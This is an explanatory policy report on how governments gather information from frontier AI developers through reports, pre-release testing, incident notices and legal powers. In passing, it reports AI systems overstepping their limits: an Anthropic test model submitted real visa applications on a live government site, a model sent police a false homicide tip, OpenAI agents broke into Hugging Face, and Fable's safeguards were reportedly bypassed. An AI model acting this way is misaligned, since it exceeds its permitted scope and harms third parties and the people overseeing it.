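# How governments gather information on frontier AI risks to national security and use it to set standards

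## What governments ask frontier developers, and how the practice began

Several governments collect information about the most capable artificial intelligence models from the companies that build them. They ask what a model can do, how well the company protects it, and what has gone wrong with it. They use the answers to judge risks to national security and to write standards, meaning agreed methods or minimum requirements for judging a model or a company's conduct. The practice began in the United States in 2023 with a set of promises from companies, became a legal duty within months, lost its legal basis in January 2025, and returned during 2026 in a mostly voluntary form. Meanwhile, the European Union and a few American states wrote their own duties into law.

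### Frontier models and dual-use capabilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Because "most capable" is hard to write into a statute, lawmakers usually use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, which, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), appears in both a failed Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take about 116 days. The threshold therefore covers companies with very large data centres and few others, but training compute is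 only a rough indication of what a model can do.

Security officials have a narrower concern, dual-use capability, which means an ability with civilian uses that could also serve serious harm. Finding flaws in software is the clearest case. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described current models as able to find previously unknown vulnerabilities on their own, write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and carry out complex cyber operations with very little human input. These abilities are useful both to attackers and to anyone who has to defend a hospital network. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, supports the defensive use. It provides for a joint effort with industry to find flaws and distribute patches, and directs officials to look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities.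 The same problem exists in biology, where much of what helps a vaccine researcher understand a pathogen would also help someone trying to make a worse one. Officials ask about such abilities in detail largely because a simple ban would block the defensive uses along with the harmful ones.

Governments have to ask developers what a new model can do because they cannot see for themselves. Engineers train a model on enormous quantities of text, code and other data rather than programming its abilities directly, so they have to run tests to find out what it has learned. At that stage the model exists only on the company's own computers, where staff may already be using it for their work, and outside officials have nothing to examine. Officials also depend on the developer after something goes wrong, because the developer usually keeps the logs of what the model did.

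The developer is nearly always in the best position to learn of an incident first, but it may not read its logs promptly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained about the delay. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, points out that the public learned of recent incidents not only from AI firms but also from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies that rogue AI agents had broken into.

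### Scheduled reports, pre-release testing and incident reports

A scheduled report is due at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have required developers to notify it every quarter of large training runs under way or planned. Such reports let officials learn about a powerful model before its training is finished. But the company writes them, and it can include only what it has already learned about its own model.

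In pre-release testing, a government body examines the model itself before the public can use it. The June 2026 order set up a voluntary version. *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (SOFX, 2026) reports that developers may give federal agencies access to an advanced model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, uses classified benchmarks to determine which models need this scrutiny. Testing means the government does not have to rely on the company's account, but examiners have only a short time with the model and find mostly what they thought to test for.

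An incident report gives notice that a specific harmful or dangerous event involving a model has happened. Hoefer describes an example involving one of Anthropic's test models. The company had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government. Incident reports are needed for events like this, which a quarterly questionnaire would probably not cover and a tester would probably not think to look for, but they arrive only after the event.

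Governments can get safety-test results by more than one of these routes, and news coverage tends to blur them. In January 2024 the Biden administration began requiring developers to hand over the results of tests they had run themselves, which is a form of reporting. It counts as testing when CAISI or the NSA runs the test, and the difference should affect how far anyone trusts the result.

### Who receives the information

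The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls and surveys defence-related industry. Its survey work brought it into AI. The 2023 reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence, and BIS already knew how to run such surveys. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests models and depends on developers' cooperation.

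The AI Act empowers the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, to supervise the makers of general-purpose models. In California, developers report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

These bodies set different thresholds for reporting. In arguably one of the more alarming AI incidents of the year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. GovAI adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation after the notice is submitted.

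### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest recipient, the "Super Intelligence Force", is still being set up. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 in a social media post, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, five days after six technology companies had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge. The force deals with AI systems that exist now. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in general, though the term usually means a machine that far exceeds human ability.

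Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is its chair. He took that post in August, and in it he coordinates 18 intelligence organisations, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump megint lépett egy váratlant MI-ügyben* (2026); he earlier headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The vice chairs are

- Emil Michael, the defence department's under secretary for research and engineering,
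- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency.

Infostart's list of members also includes Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The outside participants are the investor David Sacks, who held the White House AI post before Clayton, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) noted that the force reports to Trump and to Wiles, who is also a member.

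The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report to Trump. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the members first met officially and adopted their charter, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Infostart adds a review of how the government handles incidents, with proposals for responding better under the powers that agencies already have. The force may also end at the deadline, because according to a White House summary of the first meeting, reported in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the group itself was established for 120 days. In that case, another office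 would have to take over any reporting system it has built.

Michael is to create ways for developers to send what the White House calls "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems. Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, oversee the Accord's implementation. The force has also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and what the White House calls "model control and accountability". Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead the study.

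The task force has limited authority. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. Under its charter, the task force would reportedly examine whether the law should require developers to notify the government of breaches, which suggests that the drafters did not think existing law settled the matter. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, Hindustan Times reported.

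### A short chronology

- July 2023: seven companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks with governments. The promises were voluntary.
- October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Using the Defense Production Act, he directed the Commerce Department to require reports from the developers of the largest models.
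- January 2024: the administration began to put the duty into practice. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, noted that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was still to write a uniform framework.
- September 2024: BIS proposed its rule for quarterly reports.
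- January 2025: Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, and the BIS proposal lost the order it had been meant to carry out. Three days later he signed another order, with its text in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, which cleared away other AI policies as barriers to American innovation.
- July to December 2025: the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July. California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York followed with its RAISE Act in December.
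- February 2026: the White House wrote to the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's frontier AI bill, under which developers would have had to report safety incidents within 15 days. The bill died there, as Broadband Breakfast reported.
- Spring and summer 2026: CAISI made new testing agreements with developers, and Trump signed the June order on voluntary access. On 25 June a House member introduced a bill to make developers report dangerous capabilities, the subject of PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The broader FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
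- July to October 2026: developers and their victims disclosed a run of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their instructions. On 29 September six companies signed the Accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sums up as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and the task force followed.
- December 2026: on the 3rd, officials and the signatories agreed on dates for the first controls, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. Several federal bills and drafts were in circulation, some of them with mandatory incident reporting, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas would reach a final law.

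In February the White House fought a state bill that would have made incident reporting compulsory, but by October its own task force was telling companies to report incidents immediately. These positions are compatible if the White House objects to fifty separate state regimes rather than to reporting itself. Still, the February letter left Utah without a reporting requirement, and the October warning did not create a federal one. Congress may now do so. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, and Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand its incident reporting, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

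### What each side fears

Supporters of collection fear that officials will learn of a danger too late, or only because a company chose to tell them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that favours compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Some in Congress fear that even good information will change nothing. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, for example, wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Among critics, Trump has argued that more regulation would hold the United States back against China. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel that he fears conflicting state requirements would cost smaller businesses the most,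 as reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Legal exposure should concern supporters too. A candid incident report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer observes that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. A company that expects its report to be used against it in court therefore has a good reason to write a vaguer one.

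## Deciding what the information is for

Officials who receive a vague report from a developer often have no second source to check it against. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which means that one party knows something the other needs to know and cannot easily find out. It is the main reason for governments to demand reports from AI developers, and regulators of tobacco, tyres and chemicals faced the same problem decades earlier. The asymmetry explains why officials have to ask for information, but what they should ask for depends on the decisions they have to make. Some information would not change any of those decisions, even if it were accurate.

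### Why companies know more than they tell

Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, listed what a regulator has to find out before writing a rule: how likely and how serious a harm is, what causes it, what companies could do differently, and what each remedy would cost and what other harm it would do. Companies learn most of this in the ordinary course of business, from their own tests and from complaints. Officials who try to work it out from outside can waste a lot of effort. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration wanted to know whether cigarette makers were adding nicotine. Its chemists worked almost around the clock, testing tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, and learned nothing useful. The agency learned more by finding current and former industry employees, one of whom confirmed that the technology for nicotine-free tobacco existed.

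A legal power to demand documents is of limited use because officials have to know what to ask for, companies can contest the demand, and those that comply rarely offer more than they were asked for. A regulator does far better when a company will answer follow-up questions, so it needs to understand when a company would agree to do that.

Coglianese and colleagues answer with a game between two firms. Each firm gets 10 if both stay silent and 6 if both reveal what they know. If only one reveals, it gets 8 and the silent firm gets 0. Both do best by staying silent, provided each trusts the other to do the same. That trust has to be fairly strong, because a firm does better to reveal if it thinks the chance of its rival revealing is above one in four. Now suppose one firm could meet new rules more cheaply than its rival, so that it would get 11 by revealing alone. It will then reveal whatever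 the rival does. The rival can foresee this and reveals too, so they end up with 6 and 4 instead of 10 each.

A regulator can look for one firm that gains from disclosing information, or reward disclosure so that a firm does gain, instead of trying to win over the whole industry. In the 1970s the makers of aerosol products opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbon propellants, until S.C. Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them. The company had developed a water-based propellant twenty years earlier and had little to lose. Its announcement also showed officials that a ban was feasible.

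The game fits some AI information better than the rest because it assumes that what one firm reveals exposes the whole industry. That is roughly true of facts such as how well a type of safeguard works, but an incident report mostly concerns the company that files it. A developer that reports an incident when its rivals stay quiet bears the embarrassment and legal exposure alone, so governments should expect incidents to be harder to learn about than general facts about the technology. CSET, a technology and security think tank at Georgetown University, similarly says that companies may keep quiet about advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and about incidents to protect their reputations.

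Developers' promises to share information can leave them discretion over whether to do so. In one safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company says it will "aim to share" information with the authorities if a model poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety. The assessment gave the company half marks on this point because of wording such as "may" and "aim to". However, some developers want the government to stay involved. Companies including OpenAI have talked to the administration about the importance of preserving CAISI's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

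A duty to disclose covers only what a company has found. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip 81 days after the event, but the company itself did not know for the first 72 of those days, going by the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). A duty to report immediately would have shortened the delay by only nine days. Victims may not notice either. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported that some of the organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into during testing never did. Coglianese and colleagues observe that a company may prefer not to look for problems if knowing about them would bring pressure for costly changes. Governments therefore sometimes have to require companies to look for problems as well as disclose them.

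The case for applying all this to AI is older than the current reporting rules. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that governments should themselves measure AI systems over time. Otherwise, they predicted, deployments would keep surprising policymakers, who would respond with hurried and imprecise laws. Under their plan, officials would mostly study published research and products on the market, and would see no more of a company's information than an ordinary customer could.

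That limit was reasonable when so much of the field published its work, but it is harder to defend now. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers running highly capable models internally to automate their own research, with little outside oversight. Ordinary customers cannot see those models. The paper proposes that developers disclose what such models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who is in charge of them.

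### Five decisions and what each one needs

Planning defence supply is the use closest to the Defense Production Act, on which BIS based its 2024 proposal. Planners need to know which companies across the industry can train frontier models, how much computing hardware they have, and who holds the finished models. Totals that companies update a few times a year are enough. Whittlestone and Clark give an example of how a government might act on what it learns. If it saw AI for cyberattack advancing much faster than AI for defence, it could try to restore the balance, for instance by putting more money into cyberdefence.

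Defenders need technical details quickly. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software, the hospital's IT staff need to know what kind of flaw and what to patch before attackers get hold of a similar model. They don't need to know who developed it. CSET suggests that a body such as CAISI or BIS, both in the Commerce Department, could receive reports of growing cyberattack capabilities and pass them to an agency like the Department of Homeland Security, which is equipped to protect the information and act on it.

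To decide whether to hold or allow a model's release, officials need evidence about that model and its safeguards before the launch date. Someone with the power to block the release also needs to read the evidence before deciding. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its findings seem to have had little influence. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a test result affected a dispute like this, but nobody in the federal government was legally required to listen to CAISI.

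After an incident, officials have more immediate questions about whom the model affected, what exactly it did and whether it has stopped. When Anthropic's model filed visa applications on the State Department's live website, officials told the company at once to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat, Jay Clayton said (MeriTalk, 2026). California may go further. In November 2026 its governor published recommendations to widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). An official with that power would need to know within hours whether the model was still running, and where.

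Standard-writers can wait months for information, but they need many comparable cases, including those in which nothing bad happened. A near miss may show them which control held, even if it gives an emergency official little to do. In October 2026 CAISI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, which asked companies to share near misses as well as incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Standard-writers also need to know what companies can achieve. US road safety officials wrote a meaningful tyre standard only after one manufacturer, Uniroyal, broke with the others and submitted its own proposal for rating tread wear, traction and resistance to blowouts. Coglianese and colleagues take this example from Stephen Breyer's work on regulation.

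A single form cannot serve all these people. A quarterly questionnaire would suit the defence planner and perhaps the standard-writer, but would be nearly useless to the hospital.

### A worked example

A report's value to a decision can be expressed in numbers. The figures here are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for a real model.

An official must decide whether to allow the release of a new model. The chance that it is dangerous is 5%. Releasing a dangerous model costs 100 units, holding back a safe one costs 8, and the correct decisions cost nothing. Without further information the expected costs are:

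- release: 0.05 × 100 = 5
- hold: 0.95 × 8 = 7.6

The official should release the model and accept an expected cost of 5.

Now the developer has to submit a report. Reports of this kind flag 80% of dangerous models, and they wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. After a flag, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 5% to about 30%, and the official should hold it. Without a flag the chance falls to about 1%, and release is right. Two kinds of error remain:

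- dangerous models that the report missed: 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1
- safe models that the official held back: 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.76

The expected cost is now 1.76, so the report is worth 5 − 1.76 = 3.24 units. A perfect report would be worth 5. If collecting and reading the report costs more than 3.24, the official is better off without it.

All of that value comes from cases in which the official acts differently because of the report. With these costs, the official should hold the model once the chance of danger passes 8/108, or about 7.4%, so a report is worth something only if it can move the estimated chance across that threshold. Suppose the chance of danger at the start is 0.1%. A flag from the same report raises it to about 0.8%, still far below the threshold, so the official releases the model either way and the report is worth nothing to this decision. The report is also worth nothing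 if the chance at the start is above roughly 26%, because the official should then hold the model even after a clean report.

Even an accurate report is useless for this decision if the official has no power to hold the model, or if someone else has already made the decision on other grounds.

In the same example, suppose the developer makes its reports vaguer, so that they flag only 40% of dangerous models. The expected cost rises to 3.76, and the value of the report falls from 3.24 to 1.24. Halving the catch rate removes more than half the value because the losses from false alarms stay the same. At a catch rate of about 15%, the report becomes worthless. A government that can get companies to write more candidly may therefore gain more than one that adds questions to the form.

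### Kolt and colleagues' proposal

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) designed a reporting system largely around candour. They want reports to make people aware of risks, push developers towards safer practice, and give policymakers enough information to regulate well. They sort the information by who should receive it.

| What developers report | Who receives it |
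|---|---|
| Development and deployment: current and upcoming training runs, computing power, data, training methods, present and expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms: safety-test results, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations: safeguards against misuse, monitoring, security standards, screening of staff and customers | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

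The paper's appendices show how detailed the reporting is meant to be. In cybersecurity, only the government would learn where the data centres for a training run are and which known flaws the developer's software contains. The wider group would hear about thefts of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any sign that a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. In biology, one item is whether a model can instruct someone how to acquire or synthesise a pandemic pathogen. The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, and the paper leaves open whether competitors should see it. It also leaves open whether reports should be due on fixed dates or once a model reaches a certain level of capability.

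The protections address specific fears that developers have about reporting. A developer worried about trade secrets gives its training details only to the government, and can limit information about dangerous capabilities to certain agencies. To protect a developer's reputation, the system removes its name from some reports before other developers and experts read them, though trusted officials still see it. Companies also fear lawsuits, and a duty to hand over test results might discourage them from testing rigorously. The proposed remedy is safe harbours, legal provisions that would shield a company from liability arising from its participation. Some developers fear being the only one to report, so the companies make a joint commitment backed by deposits, which each gets back in stages as it reports in good faith.

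Only developers that contribute information would receive any from the others. Coglianese and colleagues recommend this kind of reward for disclosure, and it seems well chosen, since a developer would like to know what went wrong at a rival's laboratory. Anonymity looks weaker, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and the authors concede that readers may be able to work out which one wrote a report from the tests it describes. The safe harbour, if drafted broadly, could leave people harmed by a model without a legal claim. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which may help explain the plan's close attention to developers' worries.

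It also sets criteria for the government agencies that receive such reports, which should be able to keep them secure, understand them, act on them, and do so impartially. CAISI is the obvious American candidate, but its record in 2026 is mixed. Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Yet it has no power to make anyone follow its findings, and in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. (The administration had by then renamed the centre CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in the title.) By those criteria, the arrangement counts against CAISI, even if it gives the findings a better chance of reaching someone who can act.

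### Data that nobody can use

Officials may collect more than they can read. Each additional report takes time to sort, and an agency short of experts may end up relying on companies to explain their own reports. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give the centre a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the hearing the article covers, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector.

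Money would not settle the matter, because nobody knows whether a given test catches 80% of dangerous models or 20%, to use the worked example's figures. *The Closing Window* (2026), which favours mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware, acknowledges that research on how AI might cause catastrophic harm is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

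Defenders of collection reply that officials need baselines and trends before any decision is due. Whittlestone and Clark point out that a single measurement is less useful than a series for some questions, because only a series shows change. A government can call in experts when something looks wrong, but without regular monitoring it may not notice the problem. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down AI research done by AI systems would do more good than harm. They still want the government to gain more visibility and expertise now, because their preferred way of slowing that research would be impossible later without preparation.

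The worked example supports this reply up to a point. At a starting chance of 0.1%, one flag did not change the official's decision. But if three independent reports all flagged the same model, the chance of danger would rise to about 34%, well above the level at which the official should hold the model. The first report is therefore worth having, provided somebody keeps it and the others follow. The reports need to be independent because three that a company draws from the same test provide little more evidence than one.

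Tracking trends is a good reason to repeat a small set of measures in the same way, but not to collect everything in case it proves useful. A trend helps an official only if someone has decided beforehand how large a change would call for action. Whittlestone and Clark warned that their own proposal could lead a government to set up a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government". They advised starting with small projects, each tied to a clear policy need and to named officials who want the answer.

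Their warning suggests several signs that information is being collected without a purpose. One is that nobody can name the official who will use the answers, or an answer that would change what that official does. The agency may also acknowledge and file reports without ever asking a follow-up question, or keep using the same form while the models change. Another sign is that the body that produces the findings doesn't share them. In June 2026, Hindustan Times reported, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. In November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. CAISI went on testing models and coordinating with other agencies, which may have used the results, so the work may still have had a purpose. But defenders outside government could no longer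 read the results, which might have helped them patch something.

The opposite fault is to have a clear purpose for the information but no power to enforce reporting. In October the White House task force called reporting and fixing AI incidents a national security duty and said it was not voluntary. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no way to monitor compliance and no penalty for companies that don't comply.

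## Finding the legal power to ask

To learn more than a company volunteers, a government needs a law that penalizes refusal. American officials can use several federal laws for this, but Congress wrote none of them with AI models in mind. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws specifically about advanced models. The powers under these laws differ a good deal in what they can force a company to disclose and how long they are likely to last.

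| Power | What it compels | Whom it reaches | Speed | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Nothing | Companies that sign | Days or weeks | Either side walks away |
| Section 705, Defense Production Act | Reports, records, testimony, inspections | Any person with information relevant to the Act | Months | A president cancels the order behind it, or the Act lapses |
| Export controls | A halt to foreign access; information only indirectly | Anyone exporting the model | Hours | The Commerce Department lifts them |
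| Federal Trade Commission orders | Documents, testimony, written reports | Most companies | Weeks or months | The commission drops the inquiry, or a court blocks it |
| State laws | Whatever the statute lists | Developers doing business in the state | A year or more to pass and start | The state repeals them, Congress overrides them, or a court strikes them down |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Documents, answers, access to the model | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Weeks for a request | EU legislators amend the Act, or the EU courts annul a decision |

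### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", if he considers it necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. He can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, and BIS relies on this provision for its surveys.

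If a company defies a subpoena, the government has to ask a federal court for an order, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable under section 705 by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the prospect of prison for an executive probably matters more. The section also protects companies. Before starting an inquiry, officials have to define its scope and purpose and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. They may not publish what a company asks them to keep confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. The section only lets the government gather information, so officials can't use it to delay a model's release.

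Most of the Defense Production Act, including section 705, expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. The 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025. However, section 705 grants its power while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. On that wording, the power lasts until 30 September 2027 even without a later renewal, so the president can still use it in December 2026. Relying on those two extra years would be risky, though. A company could argue in court that the expiry clause ends section 705 along with the other expiring sections, or that a new survey cannot help to administer an Act that has mostly lapsed. A current renewal would remove both arguments.

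The main objection to President Biden's use of the section in 2023 was that he had stretched a defence-supply survey into safety regulation. A supply survey normally collects information on who can make a product and how much they can make. Biden's order, and the quarterly reporting rule that BIS proposed under it, also covered the results of safety tests, and the duty to report had no end date. Critics said Congress would have passed a law if it had wanted BIS to oversee the safety of AI models.

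BIS replied that the armed forces would come to depend on these models in equipment and cyber defence, so the government had to know whether they were reliable and secure, as well as how many companies could build them. If an adversary can sabotage a model, its supply is not dependable. The Act's definition of national defence supports this argument because it includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. BIS also had a partial precedent from 2011, when it used the same power to ask telecommunications companies about foreign-made equipment in their networks, a question about espionage at least as much as supply.

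The reply works well for questions about stolen model weights or a developer's computing capacity. It is weaker for a question such as whether a chatbot could help a criminal make a pathogen, because the link to defence supply is weak and the government would have to rely on the words "homeland security". No court ruled on any of this before President Trump revoked the order. A court might now be less sympathetic than BIS expected, because the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

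Trump's revocation of Biden's order left section 705 unchanged, so any president can restore the reporting duty with a new order, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. Using the power also takes longer than it might seem. BIS's rule was still only a proposal when Trump revoked the order, almost fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### Promises and the Federal Trade Commission

Non-binding agreements are quicker because nobody has to establish a legal power first. CAISI and UK AISI get access to models through such agreements. The White House Accord extended the approach to company governance, though it left room for later regulation, according to AP. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Legislating the same deadline would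 have taken far longer, but a developer breaks no law by missing this one.

A broken promise can still have legal consequences if the company made it in public. The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices and has long brought cases against companies that misled customers about privacy or data security. A developer that falsely told customers an outside auditor had checked its models would risk a similar case. The FTC would find it harder to bring a case over a private assurance to officials, because it normally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead consumers.

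The FTC is also investigating AI laboratories. When it suspects that a company has broken a law it enforces, it can issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it order companies to answer written questions even when it doesn't suspect a violation. It used this power in January 2024 to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships in AI, and again in September 2025 to question seven companies about companion chatbots.

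These tools compel much the same kinds of material as section 705, and they do not expire. But the FTC's purpose is to protect consumers and competition, so it is well placed to find out whether a developer misdescribed its safeguards, but not to judge whether a model can design a weapon. It also usually keeps its investigations private, so if the probe uncovers a serious weakness, the people who write safety standards may not hear of it for a long time.

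### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The most forceful American measure of 2026 was a set of export controls rather than a request for information. The Commerce Department imposed them on 12 June on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use, but people could reportedly get round those safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the department ordered Anthropic to keep every foreign national from using Fable and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Under US export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

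On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had chosen to work with officials rather than sue. In the meantime it had changed its privacy policy so it could collect information about users' citizenship.

A lawsuit would almost certainly have taken longer than eighteen days, and a developer whose product is off the market has a strong reason to answer whatever officials ask. Export controls therefore help governments gather information even though they directly compel little of it. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law under which companies challenge federal agencies in court, which makes suing even less attractive. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to the models, sued anyway.

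HSF Kramer connects the episode with BIS's growing use of "is informed" letters, in which the bureau tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. BIS has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia. It can impose or reverse these requirements quickly because it doesn't have to issue a public rule. The episode was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, though it had often used them to restrict chips and other computing hardware.

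### The licensing dispute

The June controls came ten days after Trump signed his executive order on voluntary review. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the administration still says that developers may offer their models for review but need no permission to release them. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of access before release, and the final order gave it 30.

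The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, does not believe the review is voluntary. In its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. He points out that Congress authorised none of this and that the rules are secret. The administration reportedly finished its framework for the review in early August and declined to publish it.

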